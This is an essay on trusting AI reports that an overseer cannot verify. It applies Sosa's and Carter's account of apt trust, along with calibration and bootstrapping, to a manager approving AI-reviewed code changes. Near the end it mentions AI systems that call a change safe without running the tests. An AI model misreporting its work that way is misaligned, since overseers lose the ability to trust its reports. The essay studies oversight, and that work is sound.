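# Competent trust in AI reports when the overseer cannot verify their reliability

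## What it means to oversee an AI system without being able to check it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system does and steps in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer is the person responsible for accepting, rejecting or acting on what the system reports. To step in at the right moment, the overseer must be able to recognise when a report is wrong, and some overseers cannot.

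Suppose an AI system sends a manager 1,000 reports every month, each stating that a change to the company's software is safe to install, meaning that it will neither break the software nor give attackers a way in. The system's reliability is the share of these reports that are true. The manager does not know that share, and she cannot read the code because she has never learned to program.

This arrangement is plausible. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,675 changes to instruction files, which hold the standing directions for AI coding agents. AI systems had both written and reviewed 417 of the changes, and an AI was the only reviewer in 148 cases (5.5% of all changes). Developers seem wary of this approach. Participants in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI tools to raise issues for human reviewers, but not to approve changes or have the final word. Requiring human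 approval does not necessarily help, however. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about the work can still satisfy a rule that only asks someone to approve or reject it.

### One report, or the whole system

The manager might want to check whether report 417 is true or how often the system's reports are true, and may be able to check either one without being able to check the other.

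Suppose she can afford an outside engineer for two days, and he examines change 417 and confirms that it is safe. That settles whether report 417 was right, but it is little evidence that the system is reliable, since a system that is right only six times in ten would have had a 60% chance of passing the same test. Now suppose she has no engineer, but an independent laboratory has run the system on 10,000 similar changes with known outcomes and found that 98% of its reports were true. She can expect about 20 false reports in the next 1,000, but she can't tell which ones they will be.

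Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, as when a designer watches the system's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it. The radiologist needs medical knowledge and the patient's scan, while the designer needs aggregate data, often over days or weeks. In larger organisations, different people often do these jobs, but the manager has to do both, and four causes can hinder her.

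### Why the overseer cannot check

The most obvious reason an overseer can't check an AI system is missing expertise, though some checks need very little of it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), which is about university mathematics, calls a check bounded when it confirms an answer with little effort and without redoing the work. A student who could never have solved an equation can still substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides agree. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible, takes about as much competence as doing the work, and often more. The manager can do some bounded checks, such as opening the program after a change to see whether it still prints invoices, but checking whether the change has left a gap for an attacker is unbounded.

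Lumbroso describes a project that gives an idea of how far bounded checks can go. He had AI systems build a whole mobile application without needing to read the language they wrote it in. He tested whether he could carry out each task the application was meant to support, looked at screenshots, and read the reasons given for each technical choice. By his own account, he could verify that the application served its purpose. He could read and dispute the technical reasons, but only someone else could have verified them. This is one skilled practitioner's report of his own work, so the manager should probably expect to get less far.

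Knowing that an AI's reports may be wrong does not make up for lacking the skill to check them. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", or building software by describing to an AI what one wants. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no programming background. All three groups held broadly similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but about 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before use, while the non-developers were the only group to report never checking it. These are self-reports, but the pattern fits the account of security in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026), which says that experienced developers may be able to validate the code, while other users may miss security holes in what they have built.

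Expertise also doesn't help when the ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system, comes late or never. A flaw can sit in the software for two years before an attacker finds it. If the program crashes the day after installation, the manager learns that the report was false, but a month without problems is only weak evidence that the report was true. When she rejects a change, it isn't installed and nobody finds out whether it would have been safe, so her record of outcomes covers only the reports she accepted. *To Copilot and Beyond* describes a related difficulty with changes that break something that used to work. The warning signs are scattered across several systems and past incidents, and each looks harmless by itself.

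Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that people can match their trust to a system's trustworthiness only if somebody can judge whether its outputs are correct, and that for many real decisions nobody can. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI which path to take before a storm. There is an answer to which path is shorter, but the hiker cannot settle which path will avoid an injury. The manager is better placed because the reports she receives are at least true or false. Still, finding out late whether they are true hinders both kinds of checking, because reliability is measured by counting true reports, and she cannot count them until she knows which are true.

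A third cause, lack of access to the system or its test data, mainly prevents the overseer from knowing how reliable the system is. The vendor may run the system on its own computers and show the manager only finished reports. Gaube and colleagues list some of the evidence an overseer would want, including valid confidence estimates, comparisons with outside benchmarks, and signs that the present cases differ from those used to train the system. Monitoring suffers when this evidence is hidden, delayed or scattered. Professionals face this problem too. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) notes that reviewers must accept or reject AI-written code changes, often without a clear view of how reliable the agent is. Because these reviewers can read the code, they may well be able to judge a single change without knowing the agent's record.

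Finally, a reliability figure goes out of date. Vendors replace one version with another, and a record of 5,000 reports from the spring version is evidence about that version, not its replacement. The figure can also change when the system stays the same but the mix of tasks changes. Suppose 99% of reports on changes to screen text are true, but only 80% of those on changes to the payment code. In a month with 900 text changes and 100 payment changes, the manager should expect 29 false reports. If the company then rebuilds its payment system and the split becomes 500 and 500, she should expect 105. Overall reliability has fallen from 97.1% to 89.5%, and she will not anticipate the drop unless she knows the two separate figures. Benk and Sokol add that working with an AI may alter the user's beliefs or goals, and with them the standard by which the user judges it.

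### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on a report. A manager who installs change 417 because of report 417 relies on that report, whatever she thinks of the system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that AI researchers still use, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A person can therefore have trust without reliance, or the reverse. A manager under a deadline may install every change while doubting half of them, and another may trust the system but not rely on it because she lacks the time to set it up. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction between being willing to accept vulnerability and acting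 on advice.

Philosophers usually think trust requires more than this. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will, whereas we can rely on a person's habits, fear or greed. The difference shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* collects objections to this account. People seem to trust strangers without presuming good will, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

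Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment rather than good will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may rely on the leftovers, but this isn't trust, because the person never committed to providing them. According to a summary from the University of St Andrews, Hawley also held that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. We don't distrust a table for failing to tell the time, because it has no commitment to do so. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* argues against her view and then proposes a way to repair it.

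On either account, it is doubtful that the manager trusts the AI system at all. She may trust the vendor, which has made promises, and merely rely on the software. Other philosophers do not separate trust from reliance, and hold that trusting is just relying on someone because the risk seems low. The manager's problem is much the same whoever is right. She can rely on the system wisely or foolishly, and can be lucky with it, just as a person can with an alarm clock. Lee and See's less demanding sense of trust is enough for asking how well she does this.

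Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They call trust that falls short of capability distrust, and their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Undertrust is a clearer name for this, because Hawley uses "distrust" in a different sense. If reliability varies from 60% on some kinds of change to 99% on others, but the manager's trust only varies between "fairly sure" and "quite sure", her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Her trust has high specificity if it depends on the particular function and moment instead of the system's general reputation.

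Appropriate reliance means accepting correct reports and rejecting incorrect ones, case by case, and an overseer can have calibrated trust without achieving it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance and stresses that high or low trust scores do not reveal it. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 reports are true and the manager believes that exactly 950 are. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but if she accepts every report, she still installs 50 unsafe changes. If she instead rejects 50 reports at random to match the error rate, she will on average reject two or three false ones and more than 47 true ones, so her correct decisions drop from 950 to about 905. To do better than accepting everything, she needs some way to tell true reports from false ones.

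The usual experiments assume, at least in part, that people have some way to check the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers looked at whether they changed their minds in the right cases. The manager can only guess at a first decision. Raees and Papangelis note that people often rely too much or too little on AI even in those easier conditions.

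### What a stated confidence would add

Some systems attach a confidence to each report, and this looks like the missing means of telling reports apart. A system's stated confidence is calibrated, in the ordinary statistical sense, when it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 reports given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be true; of 100 given with 60% confidence, about 60. In general, for every confidence level *c*,

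P(report is true | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

Even when a system is calibrated, the number of true reports will vary by chance. If the reports are independent, usually between 84 and 96 of every 100 made at 90% confidence will be true. Suppose the manager receives 600 reports at 99%, 300 at 90% and 100 at 60% in a month. If the system is calibrated, about 594, 270 and 60 of these will be true, or 924 in all, and it would make sense for her to send the 100 reports at 60% to an engineer. If only 210 of the 300 reports at 90% turned out to be true, the system would be overconfident at that level, because it would be right 70% of the time.

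A system can be calibrated without being of much use. If it attaches 95% confidence to every report and is right 95% of the time, it is calibrated, but the manager still has 50 false reports in every 1,000 and cannot tell which they are. A worse problem is that she cannot check the stated confidence either. To learn whether "90%" means 90%, somebody has to count how many of the reports given that number were true, which requires the ground truth she lacks.

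The manager therefore has to decide whether to trust the system when she can check neither its individual reports nor its overall reliability. Two managers in this position might choose their systems differently. One adopts hers because she likes the vendor's presentation, while the other uses a method that does tend to pick out reliable systems. Both systems turn out to be right 99% of the time, but only the second manager owes her success to skill. Philosophers call trust that succeeds through skill "apt". Can a manager's trust be apt under these conditions, and if so, can she know that it is? The second manager may have no better evidence that her method works than the first has that a good presentation indicates a reliable system.

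## The competence account of trust

The word "apt" comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who treats knowledge as a kind of successful performance. He calls any attempt with an aim a performance, and he evaluates beliefs, which aim at truth, in the same way as an archer's shots, which aim at a target. A shot is successful if it hits, competent if it comes from the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. A shot can be both successful and competent without being apt. In one of Sosa's cases, an archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. The shot was competent, but it would have missed without the second gust. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, meaning a belief that is true because the believer is competent, so a lucky guess isn't knowledge.

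J. Adam Carter's *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust* (2019) applied this scheme to trusting, and his *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024) extended it to distrust, negligence and monitoring ("telic" means having to do with aims). Carter mainly asks what it takes to trust well, whereas most philosophers who write about trust ask what the attitude consists of or what makes a person worthy of it.

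### Skill, shape and situation

A competence is a disposition to perform well enough in some domain, and the success rate required varies by domain. A baseball player who hits safely in 30% of attempts is competent, while a cyclist who falls off more than half the time is not. Sosa divides a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. In driving, the seat is the skill itself, which lies in the driver's brain and body and remains even when the driver is drunk or asleep. Shape is the driver's present condition, such as being awake and sober. Situation is the surroundings, such as the lighting and the state of the road. We judge whether someone has the skill by how reliably they would drive in proper shape and in a proper situation, so a crash on sheet ice doesn't show that the driver lacks it. What counts as proper depends on the conditions in which people care about good driving.

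To apply this to trust, Carter needs to identify the aim of trusting. He starts from the idea that we trust people when we take a more than negligible risk in hoping they will take care of things as we have entrusted them. Trust succeeds when they do. Someone can trust successfully without trusting well, as when a gullible person happens to pick an honest partner. People also trust badly by being too cynical, by misjudging what they stand to lose, or by failing to see how much the other person would gain from a betrayal. Competence in trusting is then a disposition to trust successfully with enough reliability when in proper shape and properly situated.

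Proper shape for trusting includes normal mental functioning, especially the ability to assess risk. It also requires that nobody has manipulated the person into trusting. If an impostor poses as a doctor so well that even the most cautious patient would believe him, the patient's mistake doesn't count against her competence. Carter distinguishes this from deception that happens after the person has begun to trust. Someone can still betray a competent truster, just as a good basketball player sometimes misses a free throw.

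A situation is proper when the risk to the truster, and the effort and skill the task demands of the trustee, are within normal bounds. If a clerk could steal a fortune with no chance of being caught, someone who trusts the clerk and loses the money may still be good at trusting in ordinary life.

The manager who oversees the AI coding system is out of shape, in this sense, if the vendor won her trust with a rigged demonstration that no customer could have seen through. It is harder to say whether she is properly situated. Most of us have some idea of what we can ordinarily ask of a person. Finding a subtle security hole in a large program takes unusual skill for an engineer, but perhaps not for an AI system built to do it, and it isn't obvious whether engineers or such systems set the normal bounds.

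### Success that comes from competence

Carter uses the case of Inspector Pazzi, who is trying to catch an art thief, to show that trust can be competent and successful without succeeding because it was competent. Pazzi relies on a museum curator, Dr Fell, because he knows that Fell has always been trustworthy, unlike some other experts he could have asked. But the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. The coin lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi chose his helper competently, but his trust succeeded because of the coin.

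On this account, a person trusts aptly if and only if the success of their trust manifests their complete competence in trusting, meaning skill together with proper shape and situation. The manager could fail this test even if she chose her system by a good method. If a fault makes the system label every change safe one afternoon, and change 417 happens to be safe, then report 417 is true by luck, and her trust in it is no more apt than Pazzi's.

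A person can trust aptly without being able to state good reasons for her trust. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, held that the quality of a person's trust depends on how good her reasons are for expecting the other to be trustworthy. Carter agrees that such reasons are valuable, but only when the person's underlying competence is working. Even perfectly coherent reasons for trusting would not help in a world where everyone betrayed everyone. He also allows that a person may not consciously endorse whatever makes her a reliable truster. A manager might therefore trust aptly if she has a good feel for which systems to rely on but cannot explain it to her board. The board could not tell her apart from a colleague whose feel is worthless, and she might not know whether her own is any good.

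### Judging the limits of one's own competence

Mr X overestimates his own charm. He entrusts Mrs Y with a piece of information that she has no great temptation to pass on. The risk is ordinary, and she keeps the information to herself. According to Carter, his trust may well be apt, because he is reliable enough in situations like this one. But he would just as readily have told her a secret that she could have sold for a huge sum with little danger of being caught, and he would not have been reliable in that situation. He doesn't know the limits of his competence, so he stayed within them only by luck.

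Carter compares Mr X to a basketball player who scores from just inside his reliable range but would also have taken the shot from further away. Good players want both to score and to take shots that they are likely to make through skill. We criticise them for reckless shots even when they score. Carter thinks that mature trusters likewise aim both to trust successfully and to trust aptly. To achieve the second aim reliably, they need a further competence, the ability to judge when their trust would be apt. Carter calls this second-order trust competence "meta-Trust-C".

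A sound judgement of the risk is not enough by itself. In one example, Sherlock trusts Mrs Hudson with an important task, and his trust is apt. He has also judged, correctly and competently, that trusting her would be apt. But he is bored, so he flips a coin to decide whether to trust her, and his judgement plays no part in the decision.

Carter therefore defines fully apt trust, which he also calls convictive trust, by two conditions. A person's trust is fully apt if and only if

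1. it is apt, and
2. the person's own assessment of the risk, made through second-order trust competence, guides it to aptness.

The manager would resemble Mr X if she rightly accepted a report about screen text, where 99% of reports are true, but would have accepted a report about the payment code just as confidently, where only 80% are true. She would resemble Sherlock if she judged the screen-text report soundly but installed the change because of a deadline that would have made her install anything. She would meet Carter's second condition only if she installed the change because she had judged that trusting the report would be apt.

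### What a truster may take for granted

Nobody can assess every risk. Sosa points out that an athlete should consider how tired she is and how far away the target is, but isn't negligent if she ignores the chance of an earthquake. He calls what a performer may take for granted "background conditions".

Carter uses a case called Loan Payment to work out the background conditions for trust. A trusts B to repay a debt online, B repays it, and A's trust is fully apt. Repayment is easy for B because online banking works. If the world's banking systems had crashed, B would have needed rare financial and mathematical skill to repay the loan and document it correctly, and A would no longer have been properly situated. Carter holds that A may take working banks for granted even if they nearly crashed that day without A knowing. He collects five features of background conditions from Sosa's scattered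 remarks, and the table shows how they apply to this example.

| Feature | Meaning | Online banking in Loan Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The condition must hold if the relevant seat, shape or situation is in place | Repaying is an ordinary task only if the banks' systems work |
| Functional | It has nothing to do with the performance as the kind of performance it is | Keeping banks running is no part of trusting well |
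| Modal | It need not hold safely, so it might easily have failed | The systems nearly crashed |
| Epistemological | The performer need not know that it holds | A never thinks about the systems |
| Normative | Making it less safe does not make the performance worse | A's trust is as good as it would have been with sturdier systems |

The same goes for A's exposure to a stock market crash, and for the chance that hackers might have stolen A's identity and made it very hard to repay A, or that someone might have drugged or hypnotised A beforehand. By analogy, the manager can presumably take the electricity supply to the vendor's computers for granted. The next section discusses the much harder question of whether she can also take the system's reliability for granted.

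Carter himself points out a flaw in the list of features in *De Minimis Normativism*. Professional chess requires mental sharpness, which requires normal blood glucose. Glucose therefore has the logical feature of a background condition, so a player should be free to ignore it. But serious players watch their glucose during games that can last six hours, and it would be careless not to. Sosa's theory has no rule for deciding such cases. Requiring players to attend to whatever concerns them as chess players might repair the theory for chess, but not for beliefs, because almost anything can concern a person trying to find the truth, and so almost no belief would be fully apt.

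Carter replaces background conditions with an account of negligible risk based on the rules that sustain a practice. Following the philosopher John Turri, he says that a rule sustains a practice if the value of following it explains why people keep following it. Some of these rules are primary, such as "don't shoot when you are too tired" in basketball. Others are derivative and specify how to meet a primary rule, such as "watch for signs of tiredness". A risk belongs to the practice if a performance that failed to be apt in that way would break a primary rule. Such a risk is negligible if and only if following the derivative rules that sustain the practice could not easily make the performance safer against it. A fully apt performer can ignore risks that are negligible or do not belong to the practice, but has to attend to the rest.

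He tests this on the basketball player Stephen Curry, practising free throws at midnight. In one version, a beaver gnawing through a utility pole outside nearly causes a blackout. No rule of basketball tells players to watch for sudden darkness, so Curry can ignore the beaver, and his shot is fully apt. In another, lactic acid is building up in his muscles and, without noticing, he is almost too tired to shoot reliably. Players do watch for tiredness, and doing so would have helped, so his shot is apt but not fully apt. In a third, an anaesthetic gas leaking from a hole in the court has almost made him too tired. Shooting while too tired would break a rule, but the usual signs of tiredness would not easily have warned him. A gas detector could have, but basketball players don't carry them, so the risk is negligible and the shot is fully apt.

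Carter applies this account to trust by asking which rules sustain cooperation. A patient may ignore the risk that a once-in-a-lifetime computer fault will make her doctor prescribe the wrong drug, because no rule that sustains cooperation between doctors and patients would protect her from it. By the same reasoning, A can still ignore the banking crash, but Mr X cannot ignore how much Mrs Y would gain by betraying him. The manager probably cannot ignore an unannounced change of version if a glance at the vendor's release notes would reveal it.

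"Negligible" is misleading here, because a risk can be negligible in Carter's sense without being small. A slightly larger dose of the gas would have left Curry too tired to shoot reliably. If an AI system had a serious flaw that no established check would easily reveal, the manager might be free to ignore it on this account, however likely it was to cause harm. The rules of basketball and medicine have had a long time to settle, whereas people have only recently begun to oversee AI coding systems. An overseer could follow every rule her profession has so far found worth keeping and still miss things that she would find under better rules. She could therefore be unsafe even if she ignored only the risks that, on Carter's account, she can ignore without negligence.

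### Trusting deliberately, and checking up on people

A person who hands a coat to a cloakroom attendant usually trusts the attendant without thinking about it. Carter calls this implicit trust and says it aims only at success. Deliberative trust has a more demanding aim, which is to trust if and only if trusting would be apt. When deliberative trust is apt and is guided by the person's second-order judgement, it is the fully apt trust of the 2019 paper.

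The "only if" means that a person can do well by declining to trust. If the manager rejects a report because she sees that she could not trust it aptly, she has met her aim, even if the change would have been safe. The "if" counts against being too cautious, since a manager who rejected everything would never trust ineptly but would miss many chances to trust aptly. A manager can meet this standard and still make many wrong decisions about single reports. If 80 of 100 reports on the payment code are true, and she rejects all 100 because such reports are beyond her competence, she may have done exactly what deliberative trust requires, although 80 of those decisions were mistaken.

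Judging risk in this way may seem at odds with trust. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. Wanderer and Townsend describe a parent who spends an evening out watching the babysitter through a hidden camera. Gathering evidence about whether the babysitter is trustworthy seems rational, but the parent isn't trusting her. Carter replies that second-order trust competence mainly involves examining oneself and one's circumstances, rather than spying on the other person. For example, a truster may ask whether she is being manipulated, or whether the stakes are too high for her judgement to be reliable. Carter doesn't claim to have solved the whole puzzle about trust and reflection.

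In the book, Carter also explains which kinds of monitoring are incompatible with trust. According to Carter, trusting leaves a person open to risks too remote for any cooperative rule to deal with, and to risks she could remove only by weakening or ending the cooperation. A patient who independently checks every prescription has removed a risk of the second kind, so she is no longer trusting her doctor to prescribe correctly.

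Even this may be too strict about monitoring in general. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, separates the claim that monitoring someone is a failure to trust them from the more moderate claim that monitoring erodes trust. Against the moderate claim, she imagines a person who trusts a reliable relative with a task and can't avoid watching him do it. If she has no suspicions, watching does no harm. Gordon's second example is meant to show that even monitoring intended to reduce risk need not erode trust. Alice finds out that her partner Sam has had an affair, and agrees to stay if he ends it. She now has little confidence in his promises, but therapists who treat such couples report that checking can help trust return. This example concerns trust in a person over time, so it is consistent with Alice not trusting Sam on the evening she reads his messages.

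The manager could have an engineer check 20 of the 1,000 reports. She would then be monitoring the system, but she would still need to trust it on the other 980, where she remains exposed to error. If the engineer checked all 1,000, she would have no need to trust the system. The worry that checking might damage the relationship hardly arises with software.

### Objections to the account

Carter (2022), in *Trust as performance*, argues that trust is a kind of performance, and that this view explains good trusting better than theories that equate it with good believing or good feeling. For example, the patient who checks every prescription keeps improving her evidence, and with it her belief that the doctor is right, but she doesn't trust the doctor any better. Many philosophers would deny that trust is a performance. *The Metaphysics of Trust* describes it primarily as an attitude, a dispositional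 state that shows itself in trusting behaviour, and Carter's own 2019 definition also calls it an attitude. People go on trusting their friends while asleep, when they are not attempting anything. C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust is to stop questioning, which sounds like the opposite of performing. Carter replies in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that refraining can be part of a performance, as when an opera singer stays silent at the right moments.

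These replies leave it unclear what a person does when she trusts. Carter's answer in the book is roughly that she tries, by relying on someone, to have things taken care of as she has entrusted them. This explains trusting in terms of entrusting, and it may also count some cases of mere reliance as trust. But much of the account does not depend on Carter being right about what trust is. Someone who thinks trust is a belief can still ask whether the belief succeeds through competence, as long as beliefs can be performances. And the manager certainly does something when she accepts a report.

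In 2017, Christoph Kelp and five colleagues also challenged Sosa's claim that full aptness is the best a performance can be. One of their criticisms, as Carter describes it, is that a fully apt performer must be aware that the performance would be apt, which seems to imply that it couldn't easily have gone wrong. Yet Sosa's theory counts Curry's shot as fully apt, even though it nearly went wrong because of the beaver. Carter notes that Sosa sometimes requires only an "assessment" of the risk, which is weaker than awareness and arguably avoids the contradiction. Sosa has continued to revise the theory, and according to Greco's review of Sosa's 2021 book, *Epistemic Explanations*, he now regards his earlier version as a first approximation.

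Full aptness may also not be worth the trouble. Suppose two managers aptly trust the same system, whose reports are true 98% of the time, but only one of them can tell when her trust would stop being apt. The vendor then replaces the system with a version that is right 70% of the time. The manager with second-order trust competence stops relying on it, while the other accepts about 300 false reports in the next 1,000, up from about 20. If the vendor had kept the old system, the two would have done equally well. Full aptness therefore seems to be worth most to overseers whose systems and tasks change often. Carter would probably say that the more discerning manager's trust was a greater achievement even before the change, but a company might reasonably not care about that.

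The most important objection for AI is that the 2019 paper is about trust between people. Carter expressly sets aside the sense in which we trust a rope or a car's brakes. Carter also later made the conditions for successful trust more demanding. If I trust you to repay a loan, I aim for you to repay it through your trustworthiness. If you are trustworthy but repay only because somebody threatened you, my reliance on you succeeds but my trust fails. If an AI system cannot be trustworthy in the relevant sense, then trust in it cannot succeed, and so cannot be apt. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be trustworthy in that sense. Karen Jones, whom the 2019 paper quotes, wrote in 1996 that machinery can only be relied on but that artificial agents can be trusted. Carter leaves trust in AI models as a question for further research.

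The manager doesn't have to wait for the answer, because Sosa originally devised his scheme for beliefs. When she reads report 417 and comes to believe that the change is safe, her belief aims at the truth, whatever the system is. The belief is apt if it is true because of her competence in deciding which reports to believe, and fully apt if a competent assessment of the risk also guides it. Her belief can be true by luck, just as Pazzi's trust succeeded by luck. She can also believe a report aptly without knowing the limits of her competence, like Mr X.

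Carter acknowledges that testimony is one of the main challenges to the view that knowledge is success through ability. When a stranger gives a visitor correct directions, the visitor ends up with a true belief mostly because of what the stranger knows. The AI system likewise does nearly all the work of finding out whether change 417 is safe. A defender of Sosa could answer that the manager's part is to pick out the reports worth believing, and that her belief is apt if her skill in doing this helps explain why it is true. But if she accepts every report indiscriminately, it is hard to see how she is using that skill on report 417, although she may have used some when she chose the system.

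How much the manager should inquire before believing a report depends partly on what she has heard about the system. Carter imagines a person looking at a surface that appears red. A hidden joker controls both the surface and the light, and could as easily have shown a white surface under a red lamp. This time the surface is red and the light is normal, so the person's belief is apt. But the person has been warned about jokers, and a good rule of inquiry is to rule out known, nearby errors. If the person searches carefully and finds nothing, the belief still falls short of being fully apt, because the joker is there, but the person is not to blame, as they would be after a half-hearted glance around the room. The manager is in a similar position if she has heard that systems like hers sometimes call a change safe without running the tests. If she looks hard for signs of this and misses them,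 she hasn't ruled the error out, though she has done what a careful inquirer would do.

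## Whether trust can be self-aware without independent evidence of reliability

Searching carefully for errors only helps someone who would recognise them, and the manager would miss many of the most important ones. She might still trust the system aptly, and might even know that she does. Whether this is possible depends on how much a person must know about a source before she can gain knowledge from it. Philosophers have debated this using the examples of fuel gauges, eyesight and human experts, and some of their arguments apply to AI systems better than others.

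### The argument for trusting without proof

The competence account supports a short, permissive argument:

1. A person trusts aptly if her trust succeeds because of her complete competence in trusting.
2. A person can have a competence without being able to prove that she has it.
3. Therefore, an overseer can trust an AI system aptly without being able to verify that the system is reliable.

The first premise restates Carter's definition. The second is true of many skills. For example, small children recognise their mothers' voices but cannot give evidence that they are good at it.

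Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes two even more permissive views of testimony. Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to accept whatever someone presents to us as true, as long as we understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information about their reliability. Goldman leaves open whether they are right, but he points out that such an entitlement is easily lost. In his example, a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a man describe the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. The manager cannot make a comparable check on the AI. If she keeps her entitlement to trust its reports, that may only be because she can't see the evidence that would remove it.

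The permissive argument is sound, but it only shows that apt trust is possible. The manager still needs a source of competence. If she never learns how the systems she chose turned out, she can't improve her method through practice. But she might have borrowed the method from people who did learn, such as an industry body that compiled a purchasing checklist after testing many systems on changes with known outcomes. The checklist can work even if she doesn't know its history. If she made up the checklist herself and nobody tested it, any success in picking out reliable systems would probably be a coincidence.

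### What full aptness adds

Her trust is fully apt only if a sound judgement of the risk also guides it. The permissive argument also applies here, because Carter asks for competence in judging when trust would be apt, not for proof of that competence. If Sosa is right that knowledge is apt belief, a manager even knows that her trust is apt when she aptly judges that she can trust the report aptly. According to Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt's *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), Andrea Ferrario has applied a similar idea to AI. On his account, a user's confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if it comes from a reliable assessment process, one that tends to bring perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness.

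Such a process is hard to find. Suppose 19 of the 20 systems on the market are reliable. A manager who trusts whichever system a salesperson offers her will usually succeed, and perhaps she has a modest competence that suits her market. But she would have trusted the unreliable one just as readily, so like Mr X she doesn't know where her competence ends. To judge whether she has the unreliable one, she needs information that depends on whether the system is reliable. This could be a laboratory's result or another customer's complaint, or just a feeling that tends to be right, even if she couldn't present it to her board as evidence. Without such information, no amount of skill will make her judgement reliable.

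The manager could avoid this requirement if the system's reliability were a background condition, like the working banks in Loan Payment. The functional feature on Carter's list counts against this. Keeping banks running is no part of trusting well, but telling reliable sources from unreliable ones is most of it, so the manager has to judge whether the system is reliable.

Carter's later account of negligible risk gives a less clear answer, because it seems to let overseers ignore flaws that no established check would easily reveal. A defender of Carter could answer that an overseer can always decline to rely on the system. "Don't use an untested system on the payment code" is an easy rule to follow, and it would make the overseer safer. The advice seems right, but it is unclear whether the rule already sustains the practice of overseeing AI systems, as Carter's account requires, or only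 should.

### Bootstrapping

A manager with no other evidence of the system's reliability may be tempted to judge it by the system's own reports. In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver who judges a fuel gauge this way. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), the driver, Roxanne, has a reliable gauge but no reason to think it is. She can't see into the tank or remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she concludes that the reading was correct. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no errors, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

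Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The manager could do it in four steps:

1. She reads that change 1 is safe, and believes it.
2. She notes that report 1 called the change safe and that, as she now believes, the change is safe. So report 1 was right.
3. She does the same with the other 999 reports and arrives at a perfect record.
4. She infers that the system is highly reliable.

An overseer who compares each report only with itself would get the same perfect record from a system that was right only 60% of the time, so the record isn't evidence for any particular level of reliability. Few people would reason this way openly, but a manager who says that the system has "never been wrong in a year" may be doing something similar. She has some real evidence if she means that the program has never crashed, but if she means that the system has never missed a security hole, she is probably counting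 reports that nobody checked.

Barnett also describes a more direct version. Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. A knave would also say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. The answer is slight evidence that the man isn't a fool, but no evidence that he is a knight rather than a knave. A manager who asks the system how reliable it is has the same problem, unless somebody has tested how well such answers match its performance.

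Vogel meant his case as an objection to reliabilism, which Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes as the theory that a belief is justified just in case a reliable process formed it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and logic are all reliable, so every step of her reasoning seems justified under reliabilism. The permissive argument has the same problem. If the manager can aptly believe 1,000 reports without knowing anything about the system, it is hard to say why she may not combine them to conclude that the system is reliable.

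Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Barnett thinks using a questionable source to evaluate itself is not especially bad, because we should not trust a questionable source on any subject. On this view, the manager's mistake was to believe report 1. Anyone who thinks she may believe report 1 has to reject a later step in the reasoning, which Barnett argues is difficult. If she is justified in believing that the change is safe, and can see that this means the report was right, it would be odd for her to suspend judgement about whether the report was right.

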